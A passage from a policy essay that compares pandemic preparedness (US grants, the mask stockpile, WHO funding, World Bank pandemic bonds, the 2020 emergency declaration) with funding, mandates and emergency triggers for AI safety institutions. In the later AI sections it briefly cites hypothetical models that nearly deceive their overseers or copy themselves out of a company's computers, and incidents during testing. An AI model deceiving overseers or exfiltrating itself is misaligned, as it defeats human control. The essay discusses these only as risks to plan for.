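| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State and local health departments | $918m | $675m | $735m |
| The same in 2024 dollars | $1,565m | $828m | $735m |
| Hospitals | $515m | $265m | $305m |
| The same in 2024 dollars | $878m | $325m | $305m |

After inflation, the state grants were worth 47 per cent less in the last full budget year before COVID-19 than in 2003, and the hospital grants were worth 63 per cent less. This somewhat overstates the decline, because the 2003 state figure included extra money for smallpox. The 2024 hospital figure also covers a slightly broader set of programmes than the 2019 one. Even so, the grants were not restored after SARS, H1N1 or Ebola, all of which came between 2003 and 2019.

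New emergencies sometimes drew on the preparedness money. In 2016, while Congress argued for months over Zika funding, the CDC took about $44 million from the state grants to pay for its response.

It is harder to show what the cuts did to the American response in 2020. The grants pay all or part of the salaries of nearly 6,000 preparedness staff, so less money meant fewer people. But the health department does not collect information on which states have the 15 capabilities it says a prepared state should have, such as large-scale laboratory testing. *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) reports this gap. It comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. Without that information, nobody can say how much capacity a given cut removed. Preparedness scores also predicted COVID-19 deaths poorly, so full funding might not have saved the United States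 from a bad result.

### The masks that nobody replaced

The national stockpile is a clearer case because its shortage can be measured. In 2009, it distributed 85 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that protect hospital staff, to fight H1N1 influenza. Manufacturers urged the government to restock them that year, but it never replaced most of them, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. Fortune (2020) reported that the stockpile held about 13 million when COVID-19 arrived. Federal officials estimated that a severe pandemic could use up 3.5 billion in a year. The health department placed its first bulk order on 12 March 2020, and most of those masks would not arrive until the end of April.

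The stockpile's total budget had not collapsed, though. Its regular funding ranged from $522 million in 2013 to $845 million in 2022, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), and it received $604 million in 2019. But about three-quarters of its ordinary spending on supplies between 2015 and 2021 went to smallpox and anthrax, according to *The Strategic National Stockpile* (Kuiken and Gottron, 2023), a report for Congress, so nearly two decades after the anthrax letters it was still preparing mainly for another bioterrorist attack.

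Its managers had a reasonable argument for this. The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020) reports that they gave priority to lifesaving drugs and equipment. The government is almost the only buyer of anthrax treatments, while any hospital can order masks in a normal year. The argument fails in a pandemic, when hospitals around the world order masks at once.

A yearly review of the stockpile by a group of experts from several agencies might have caught the problem. But the health department began reorganising the group in 2017, and the group missed its reviews for 2017, 2018 and 2019. After COVID-19, the department spent $6.1 billion in emergency money on the stockpile, most of it on ventilators and protective equipment. Those supplies filled the gap that COVID-19 had exposed, but they may suit the next emergency as badly as the smallpox vaccine suited COVID-19.

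### Money with conditions attached

Donors' control over WHO's budget has been a bigger problem than the budget's size. WHO can freely spend the fees that member states pay according to their wealth, but for 2020 and 2021 these came to roughly $960 million, about 16 per cent of a $5.8 billion budget. Most of the rest was voluntary money from governments, foundations and other donors, who usually specified the disease, country or project it was for. They gave much more for polio eradication, for example, than for the staff who watch for unknown diseases.

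Earmarked money tends to run for two or three years, so WHO hires many people on short contracts. The independent panel that reviewed the COVID-19 response in 2021 proposed that membership fees cover two-thirds of WHO's core budget. Member states agreed the following year to aim for half by about 2030, and they have since approved two fee increases of 20 per cent.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

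The World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to escape the cycle of panic and neglect by buying insurance before an outbreak, much as insurers do against hurricanes.

The Bank divided its $320 million of three-year bonds into two classes. The safer class, worth $225 million, paid a benchmark interest rate plus 6.5 per cent a year. Its investors could lose about a sixth of their capital to a coronavirus and all of it to a severe influenza pandemic. The riskier class, worth $95 million, paid the benchmark plus 11.1 per cent, and its investors could lose everything to a coronavirus or to Ebola. Similar contracts called swaps added $105 million of cover. Donors, chiefly Japan and Germany, paid the interest above the benchmark, which on the bonds came to about $25 million a year (0.065 × 225 + 0.111 × 95).

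Investors lost money only if, at least twelve weeks after a coronavirus outbreak began, it had killed at least 250 people, including at least 20 in a second country, and cases were still growing in the world's poorest countries. Larger death tolls released a larger share of the money. AIR Worldwide, a private modelling firm, did the calculations from official counts.

The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 had already shown the weakness of these conditions. It killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because almost all of the deaths were in one country. Profit's *World Bank pandemic bonds will funnel $196m to 64 poor countries* (2020) notes that the bonds came under scrutiny as a result. The facility did send some money from a smaller cash fund.

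COVID-19 met the last condition for a payout on 31 March 2020, according to Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds*. AIR Worldwide reported this on 17 April, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020). On 27 April, 88 days after WHO had declared an international emergency, the facility's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, the most the contracts allowed for a coronavirus.

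Waiting for proof delayed the payout while the disease spread in the poorest countries. Their reported cases rose more than sevenfold, from 4,653 on 31 March (0.62 per cent of the world total) to 35,195 on 24 April, according to Artemis, a trade publication for this kind of investment. Even so, Artemis thought the payout might arrive in time to help, because these countries still had a small share of the world's cases.

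The sum averaged about $3 million per country, too little to help much no matter when it came. In late March the United Nations asked donors for $2 billion for the pandemic response in vulnerable countries, and in May it raised the figure to $6.7 billion. The facility's whole payout was about 3 per cent of the May figure. The World Bank's own lending and grants for COVID-19, of up to $160 billion, were about 800 times larger than the payout.

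Countries probably received more from the facility than donors had paid in premiums, but its payout conditions were flawed. Investors will only sell this kind of insurance if nobody can dispute when they have to pay, so the contracts used confirmed deaths as a condition for payment. Confirmed deaths come late in an outbreak, and latest where there are few tests, but an outbreak is cheapest to stop when hardly anyone has died. The Bank did not renew the bonds when they matured in July 2020, and it closed the facility in April 2021.

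### Why neglect recurs

One explanation is that politicians gain nothing from preparedness. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They matched the vote for the president's party in more than 3,000 counties with federal spending on natural disasters over the three years before each election. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency training. They compared each county with itself over time, allowing for disaster damage and national swings in the vote.

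Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Federal spending was consistent with these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

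Healy and Malhotra also estimated the return on the neglected spending. In their data, 1 per cent more preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with 0.105 per cent less damage in the next cycle. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1 per cent was $6.7 million. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so 0.105 per cent was $49.4 million. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 of damage avoided for each dollar spent.

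Flood defences also keep working after the next election, though they wear out, and later savings count for less. Assuming 4 per cent interest and 6 per cent wear a year, each election cycle's saving is worth about two-thirds of the one before. The savings add up to about $15 per dollar spent.

This figure is often used to argue for preparedness, but it is rough. The margin of error on the saving within one cycle runs from about $1.60 to $13. The figure is also an average over past projects, so the next dollar would save less if governments already fund the most urgent ones. It concerns floods, fires and storms, which return to the same places, so it does not apply directly to pandemics. The finding about voters probably does.

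It is less clear why voters behave this way. Healy and Malhotra considered whether presidents get no credit for projects that pay off after they leave office, but voters ignored even projects that began and ended within a single term. Relief spending won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it went to collective purposes such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending serves collective purposes.

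Unlike relief, prevention is invisible when it succeeds. A family that receives a relief cheque knows what it got, but a family whose town did not flood cannot tell whether a levee saved it or the river never rose. Scott Harris, Alabama's chief health officer, makes the same point about public health in an interview in *Public Health Infrastructure in Crisis* (McKillop, Lieberman and Farberman, 2025). He says that most of the work happens behind the scenes, and that people who drink safe tap water rarely think about why it is safe.

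Other researchers blame voters less for the neglect of preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study in which people opposed such spending mainly because they lacked information about its benefits. If these findings are right, politicians neglect preparedness partly by mistake, and campaigning could correct that.

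These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's, because people can favour preparedness when a researcher asks about it and still not notice, four years later, whether the president funded any. Election results depend on what voters notice, so the voting data seem the better guide to what politicians will do.

Money that nobody defends then goes to current needs. The United States tried to prevent this in 2010 by creating a permanent Prevention and Public Health Fund, which was supposed to reach $2 billion a year by 2015. Congress has repeatedly used it to pay for other things. Trust for America's Health estimates that the fund will lose $12.95 billion between 2013 and 2029, out of the $33 billion in the original law.

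### After COVID-19

US public health spending rose steeply during the pandemic, but mostly through emergency laws. Route Fifty's *‘Chronic Underfunding’ of Public Health Threatens Lives in US, Report Finds* (2022) quotes a description of the 2021 surge as "one-time money" that health departments mostly could not use to repair old weaknesses. A pathogen genome sequencing programme received $1.7 billion in 2021, compared with a regular budget of $40 million a year. Health departments also could not easily use COVID-19 money for mpox vaccination clinics, even while the outbreaks overlapped.

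Funding began to fall within a few years. In 2023 Congress cancelled part of the unspent money in a deal over the federal debt limit. In 2025 the health department ended more than $12 billion of COVID-era grants to states and localities, as McKillop and colleagues record, though courts blocked some of the cancellations. The grants had paid for laboratories and data systems as well as the remaining work on COVID-19. The White House also proposed cutting emergency preparedness funding by 52 per cent and defended ending the hospital programme. Healthbeat (2025) found that both Republican-led and Democratic-led states objected because they could not easily replace the money.

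Congress mostly refused to cut the CDC's budget line for preparedness, which went from $938 million in 2025 to $913 million in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026). But Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the CDC had about 3,600 fewer employees than in late 2024, a fall of roughly 28 per cent. An agency can therefore lose capacity even when Congress keeps most of its preparedness funding.

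The state grants are the simplest test of whether COVID-19 broke the pattern. After inflation, they were worth about 11 per cent less in 2024 than in 2019, before the pandemic.

International money has had a similar history. Governments set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank in 2022 to help poorer countries prepare, and donors pledged about $2 billion. WHO and the World Bank had estimated that those countries needed about $10.5 billion a year in extra international funding. The fund asked for another $2 billion in 2024 and had secured roughly half of it by the end of the year. WHO lost its largest donor when the United States withdrew. Its member states approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the agency had first proposed. WHO expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026.

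### Budgets of the AI institutions

AI institutions are still in the phase of rising funding. In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on frontier AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The government promised to keep the institute's funding at its 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it needed the money. By 2025 the institute put its budget at about £66 million a year.

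In October 2026 the government added more money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) confirms "an additional £120 million investment" in the institute, but does not state over how many years. Spread over three years, it would raise the annual budget by about 60 per cent. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the announcement to growing concern after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, and money for preparedness usually follows such concern.

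The American body started much smaller. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in 2024. The Biden administration asked for several times that amount for the following year, but Congress did not provide it. The European Union's AI Office began with €46.5 million that the European Commission moved from existing programmes, and it planned to have about 140 staff. Only some of them oversee the most capable models, since the office also promotes the use of AI and helps to apply the rest of the AI Act.

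Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, mostly for data centres, or about the British institute's annual budget every two hours. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so an institute does not need to match this spending. But it has to hire from the same small group of researchers as AI developers, and it needs enough computing power to test systems that become more capable every few months. A budget that stays flat in pounds can therefore quickly become too small.

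OpenAI and Anthropic are also to give a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the government's £100 million. WHO's experience suggests some caution, because donors who choose what their money pays for also influence which problems get attention. In this case, the donors make products that the government's testers are supposed to examine.

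### A change of name and of task

An institution can keep its budget and still lose part of its purpose. The two leading AI institutes both changed their names and tasks in 2025, less than two years after they were founded.

When the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the British institute's new name in February 2025, he said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute kept testing frontier models and studying how people might lose control of them, so most of its original safety work survived.

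The American change went further. When the US institute became CAISI in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the move as an end to using safety as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept testing models, but it also took on the task of opposing foreign rules, so it now promotes the interests of the industry whose products it tests. That gives its staff a reason to play down bad results. Its name changed again, to CAISSI, in September 2026.

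Governments created both institutes by executive decision and changed them the same way. The American stockpile had a similar history, moving from the CDC to the Department of Homeland Security, back to the CDC, and in 2018 to another office of the health department. The missed annual reviews came during one such reorganisation. They were not the result of a budget cut, so someone looking only at spending would not have noticed the problem.

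### Has the trough already come?

The best evidence that AI risk institutions won't be neglected is that governments are giving them more money. AI may also hold public attention better than infectious disease does, which might help the funding last. A virus disappears from the news after an outbreak, but people use AI every day, and new models keep producing incidents.

But a government can be interested in AI without being interested in its risks. The Treasury's October package also included £60 million more for a fund that invests in British AI companies, money for chip design, and £10 million a year to study the effects of AI on jobs. The safety institute will compete with all of these in later budgets. A few years of growth are also little evidence that funding will last, since American preparedness grants had also only increased as of 2003.

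A cycle of panic and neglect is therefore *likely* in the AI institutions, for the same reasons as in pandemic preparedness. Success is invisible, few voters will reward it, and the institutes mostly depend on governments' ordinary budgets, which can change with each new minister. Britain's promise of steady funding until 2030 is a partial safeguard, but it is a policy, not a law. No AI institution has yet had to survive several quiet years, so this failure has not yet been observed. The changes of mandate that have already happened are a different kind of loss.

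### Designs that might hold

In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy medicines against biological and other attacks, so that companies could count on a buyer. This gave some stability, but Congress diverted part of the money to other purposes and returned to annual funding when the ten years ended. An AI institute with a ten-year budget would at least not have to justify itself after every quiet year, and it could offer researchers longer contracts.

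A dedicated fund can fail to protect an agency's budget even if nobody raids it, because Congress can cut the agency's ordinary funding as the fund's contribution grows. In 2026 the Prevention and Public Health Fund gave the CDC $212 million more than in 2025, but Congress cut the agency's ordinary appropriation by $232 million, so the total fell slightly. Trust for America's Health now proposes a separate budget category for programmes central to national health security. This would make offsetting cuts easier to see, but Congress could still make them.

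Institutes funded by levies on developers would not have to compete for tax money. Britain already funds its financial regulator through fees on the firms it supervises, and American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992. A levy of 0.1 per cent on the four companies' capital investment in 2025 would have raised about $400 million, more than four times the British institute's budget. Revenue would also rise as the industry grew. The main objection is that an institute might become reluctant to anger the companies that pay for it. To reduce that risk, parliament could set the rate by law and give the companies no say in how the institute spends the money. The institute would then be more independent than if it relied on donated credits, which a company can withdraw.

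An endowment would give the most protection but cost the most at the start. To pay out £66 million a year at a withdrawal rate of 4 per cent, it would need £1.65 billion. Governments rarely set aside such capital for a public body, partly because parliaments then lose their yearly chance to question how the body spends its money.

None of these would pay for the response to an AI emergency, for which no international fund exists. The World Bank's bonds suggest that a fund that waits for confirmed damage in several countries would pay out only after the response had become more expensive. Letting a named official release small sums on early evidence would probably work better, accepting that some of the money will go to false alarms.

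## Did the alarm lead to action?

The World Bank's bonds could pay out only after people had died in more than one country. WHO's director-general can raise an alarm much earlier. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on 30 January 2020, before any country outside China had reported a death from COVID-19. Most governments did little in response for about six weeks.

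### How WHO declares an emergency

WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) define a PHEIC as an "extraordinary event" that threatens other states through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. A government that detects an outbreak must notify WHO if at least two of four criteria are met: the effect on public health is serious, the event is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, and other countries might well restrict travel or trade.

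After a notification, the director-general makes the final decision on whether to raise the alarm. If he thinks there is an emergency, he first consults the government of the country where the outbreak began. If they agree, he asks an Emergency Committee what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, he takes the matter to the committee anyway. Its members come from a roster of experts, and the affected country can put its case to them. The director-general must also weigh the scientific evidence and the risk of disrupting international traffic.

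In 2020 the WHO Director-General could only declare an emergency or not declare one. The International Health Regulations had no lower level of alert for an outbreak that looked worrying but was not yet understood. Declaring an emergency allowed him to issue temporary recommendations, which the regulations define as "non-binding advice" and which expire after three months unless he extends them.

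A state that went further than WHO advised and held up travellers or goods for more than 24 hours had to send WHO its reasons within 48 hours, while a state that ignored the recommendations did not have to explain itself. The rule had a sensible motive, because a country that expects trade bans has a reason to hide an outbreak. But it made the regulations better at limiting overreaction than at preventing delay.

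### Warnings before the outbreak

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board had given its own warning four months before the declaration in *A World at Risk*, which called for seven urgent actions and set markers of progress for September 2020. The new virus was spreading in Wuhan by December 2019, so governments had about three months to act on the board's advice, too little time to change much.

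Governments had had far longer to act on similar advice from bodies other than the board. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) counts 11 high-level panels and commissions that had made recommendations on preparedness in 16 reports since 2011. Governments had carried out few of the recommendations.

### From the first reports to the declaration

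The Independent Panel, which WHO's member states had asked for, also built a day-by-day chronology of the outbreak through March 2020, which Singh, McNab and colleagues published in *The Lancet*.

On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause. WHO learned of it the next day in three ways, none of which was a formal notification from the Chinese government. Taiwan's disease control centre wrote to ask about media reports, a disease-tracking website carried a machine translation of a Chinese news story, and WHO's China office noticed a public bulletin from the commission describing 27 cases.

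WHO asked China for more information on 1 January and alerted all governments on 5 January. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January, and two days later Thailand confirmed the first case outside China.

By then the most important unknown was whether people were infecting one another. WHO's technical lead said on 14 January that limited spread between people was possible and would not be surprising after SARS. But until 19 January WHO also reported that there was no definitive evidence of it. Chinese experts confirmed the spread between people on national television on 20 January.

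The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and was divided over whether to declare an international emergency. According to a WHO (2020) statement, Chinese officials reported that the virus had already passed through several generations of cases in Wuhan. Several members still thought a declaration was too early because of the alarm's "restrictive and binary nature", and the committee urged WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. On 23 January the Chinese government locked down Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people, while the committee was still advising that there was no international emergency.

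Tedros flew to Beijing, then called the committee back on 30 January. This time it agreed, and he declared the emergency the same day.

| Date (2020) | Step by WHO | Reported cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 January | Alerts all governments | 44 in Wuhan |
| 23 January | Committee still divided, no declaration | 557 in China, a few in other Asian countries |
| 30 January | Declares a PHEIC | 7,711 in China, 83 in 18 other countries |
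| 4 February | Director-general briefs member states | 20,471 in China, 176 in 24 other countries |
| 11 March | Describes COVID-19 as a pandemic | 118,000 in 114 countries |

### Was WHO late?

*COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, concludes that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before one was declared.

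The panel also criticized WHO for waiting for proof of spread between people, which it did because it based its advice to governments on the balance of existing evidence. The panel thought that WHO should have told them to assume such spread for a new respiratory virus until evidence showed otherwise. It blamed the staff less than the regulations, which it called a conservative instrument that did more to constrain rapid action than to help it.

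WHO defended its conduct in a timeline published in April 2020 (WHO 2020). WHO had set up an incident team by 1 January and sent countries guidance on detecting, testing and managing cases on 10 January. The committee's independent members could not agree on the evidence available on 23 January, and Tedros recalled them before the ten days they had suggested were up. The panel itself described WHO's early circulation of the alert as "rapid and assiduous".

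Much of this defence holds up. WHO's staff first visited Wuhan on 20 January, so until then they had depended largely on what Chinese officials told them. Tedros would have had to overrule many of his advisers to declare an emergency on 23 January. But he had the authority to do so, and that authority matters most when the committee is divided.

The panel's companion volume warns against treating the right decisions as "obvious" in hindsight, given how uncertain everyone was about a new disease at the time. Yet the main report calls it "glaringly obvious" that February was a lost month. The warning applies much more strongly to January, when experts with the same data disagreed, than to February, when every government had a formal declaration and a list of what to do.

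### The lost month

When the committee recommended the declaration, it advised that countries could still interrupt the spread if they detected cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing. All governments could read this advice that day in WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020), but only a minority acted on it comprehensively. The panel found that a large number of countries did not begin concerted action until March.

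The delay in acting was therefore much longer than the delay in raising the alarm. WHO made its declaration eight days after the date on which the panel thought the criteria were met, and another 41 days passed before 11 March. Even counting from 5 January, when every government received the first alert, WHO took 25 days to declare. Each day matters more early in an epidemic, because there are fewer cases to trace. But an earlier declaration would have helped only if governments had responded to it, and most did not respond to the declaration WHO made.

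The panel gave two reasons. Governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and "wait and see" seemed less costly than acting while they were unsure how serious the disease would be. The second reason would apply even to a well-informed government. Closing schools or quarantining travellers causes immediate disruption that voters notice, while the benefit, like that of preparedness spending, is invisible.

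Early testing rules made waiting look safer than it was. At first countries tested mainly people with symptoms who had recently been to Wuhan, so most of the cases they found had a link to China. A health minister could easily conclude that the virus was not yet spreading at home.

The alarm itself was also partly to blame. The statement of 30 January advised against any restriction on travel or trade, and asked countries to see the declaration "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China". A reader could take this as a reason to do very little. The regulations allowed governments to restrict travel if they explained why, but *Too late, already bolted*, an article on The Conversation, where academics write for the public, describes them as prohibiting travel restrictions in an emergency. Some officials may have read them the same way.

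Many governments also did not realise that a PHEIC was the highest alert WHO could issue. During February, pressure grew on WHO to call the outbreak a pandemic, a word that the regulations did not use or define. It did so on 11 March, saying that it was alarmed by the level of inaction as well as the spread. The word created no legal duties, but many governments acted soon afterwards. By March, hospitals in several countries were filling up, which may have persuaded governments more than WHO's choice of word, so their response does not show that a stronger word would have worked in January.

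An intermediate level of alert would have made it easier for the divided committee to warn countries on 23 January, but it would probably not have shortened the weeks of inaction after the highest alarm. WHO's members eventually added the "pandemic emergency", a level above the PHEIC instead of below it, to WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

Some governments acted quickly on the same non-binding advice. Several, including South Korea, Singapore and Vietnam, adapted plans and command structures from SARS or MERS, so their officials already knew who was in charge. The panel drew this lesson from 28 countries that it had chosen partly for having the best, middling and worst death rates, which makes it easy to find differences that fit a given explanation. Still, the early movers show that a government can act on a non-binding alarm, provided it has decided beforehand how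 to respond to it.

### Who can declare an AI emergency?

No official can raise an international alarm about AI, so no government has promised to respond to one. Governments could use general emergency laws within their own borders. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, for example, lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. The members of the House of Lords who asked for a "kill switch" in September evidently thought existing powers were not enough.

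The European Union has come closest to connecting an alarm with action. After an alert from the AI Office's scientific panel, the European Commission can demand information, test the model, and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it, with the threat of a fine. But the alert doesn't require the Commission to take any of these steps, so it can also decide to wait.

The EU also has an automatic trigger. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model falls into the strictest class by default if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and assess and reduce the model's serious risks. Nobody has to prove first that the model is dangerous, which avoids the argument that divided WHO's committee. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and crossing the threshold triggers routine duties, not an emergency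 response.

American law does less to tie alarms to action. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so each company sets its own trigger and the state can penalise it for not acting when the trigger is met. President Biden's 2023 executive order told agencies to test models for dangerous capabilities. Akash Wasil's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, points out that the order did not say what the government should do if a test found one.

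In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) recommended that the US government decide in advance which "red-lines" or "triggers" would activate its response plans. They gave the example of an imaginary company that uses an AI system to speed up its own research. The company learns from tests that the system is close to being able to deceive its overseers, but keeps using it because it fears that a less careful competitor will overtake it.

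Federal policy has since moved towards voluntary review. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government early access to their models, after cutting the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the arrangement is voluntary. The framework that followed in August may contain thresholds, but it is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government has kept to them.

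Six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards in the voluntary pact of 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

### A company raises its own alarm

The most detailed AI triggers are therefore in the companies' safety frameworks. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal thresholds, named decision-makers, and firm commitments to hold back a model that lacks the required safeguards. He objects that the thresholds apply only inside each company and to one kind of danger at a time. He gives the hypothetical example of a model that copies itself out of a company's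 computers but then fails to improve itself. No framework explains what other companies or governments should do in that case.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met one of these thresholds, the one in its safety policy for AI that accelerates AI progress. The threshold applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. Anthropic based its statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones.

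This is close to what the Independent Panel wanted from WHO in January 2020. The company's rule let it raise the alarm based on a forecast, and it did so without waiting for proof. But the statement appeared in a document for investors, and no government had committed to act on it.

Outsiders also had limited ways to check it. Five days earlier, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) had estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had seen internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also judged that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Like WHO in early January, the public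 depended on the party with the most to lose for information about how serious the situation was.

### Agreed limits, and how to measure them

On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and revise those limits over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

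To calculate it, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability that the model assigned to each word that actually came next:

Perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the first word, and n is the number of words. Suppose the model gave the words of a three-word passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is about 0.0156, the cube root of that is 0.25, and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. The model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

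A company can measure perplexity during training, before anyone is in danger, which is an advantage over most safety tests. But Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developer rewards success. His reply, in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), included Anthropic's own figures on perplexity and an offer to collaborate.

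The objection seems right. Practice of this kind can make a model much better at hacking or planning laboratory work without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay under the limit while its model became more dangerous. The World Bank's bonds had the opposite fault, since their trigger was closely tied to harm but was met too late.

Unlike the PHEIC, though, the proposal attaches a consequence to the trigger. A company that reached a limit would have to stop until it had shown adequate safeguards. Whether it would stop depends on who judges the safeguards and what happens if the company disagrees. Even a mediocre measure might be useful if those points were settled, but no measure would be useful otherwise.

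### Deciding in advance

The panel's two explanations for February 2020 suggest two criteria for judging other proposals. A good proposal should leave governments knowing what to do when the alarm comes and make it harder for them to wait.

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026), who also co-wrote the *Lancet* chronology, wants triggers for the risk that AI helps someone make a biological weapon. In 2023, he learned that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi advised waiting, because his team had agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases.

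He believes that AI has nothing like this. Bill Gates warned in September that AI had crossed several thresholds during the year, including one for its ability to assist a biological attack. Panjabi agrees that a line was crossed but notes that "nothing followed", because nobody had decided what should. He proposes three triggers, each with an action:

| Trigger | Paired action |
| --- | --- |
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent testing of models before release |
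| Someone orders a dangerous AI-designed genetic sequence from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing of biological design tools |
| Proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers and by automated laboratories |

These measures are sensible, but most would have to be in place before the trigger. Testing future models, for instance, does nothing about the released model that has already helped an amateur. Panjabi's 2023 plan was more complete because he knew whom he would call, and that the government would have to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. The AI version lacks a named official and a response of that kind, so a government could still choose to wait.

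The bird flu trigger also shows how much the default matters. It required evidence of spread between people, which was reasonable for a virus known for years to spread poorly that way. For the new virus in Wuhan, the same trigger would have delayed action until about 20 January, and the Independent Panel criticised WHO for waiting for such evidence. Panjabi's third trigger requires "proof", which suits a danger that officials expect to be rare. If they think the danger is likely, Anthropic's rule, which also takes expectation into account, would be safer.

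Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses. AI developers, cloud companies, critical infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for a set of scenarios, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. An authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. He cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people who could not tell where a catastrophic threshold lay invested much less in avoiding it, even though they understood the stakes. Knowing what others intend to do might counteract this.

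That would help with the first cause of the lost month. Mengesha suggests that transparency may improve coordination substantially even without legal commitment, but February 2020 is a reason for caution. Every government knew that WHO had raised its highest alarm and could see the lockdown in Wuhan, yet most still waited. His stronger option is a financial bond that an organisation forfeits if it fails to act when its declared trigger is met. Someone would have to rule on whether the trigger had been met, and companies facing a loss would press for conditions that nobody could dispute, much as investors in the World Bank's bonds did.

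Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, such as shut down a data centre or coordinate with other governments, and whether it could do so in time. This approach avoids disputes over where a threshold lies or whether anyone has crossed it, which can themselves prevent action.

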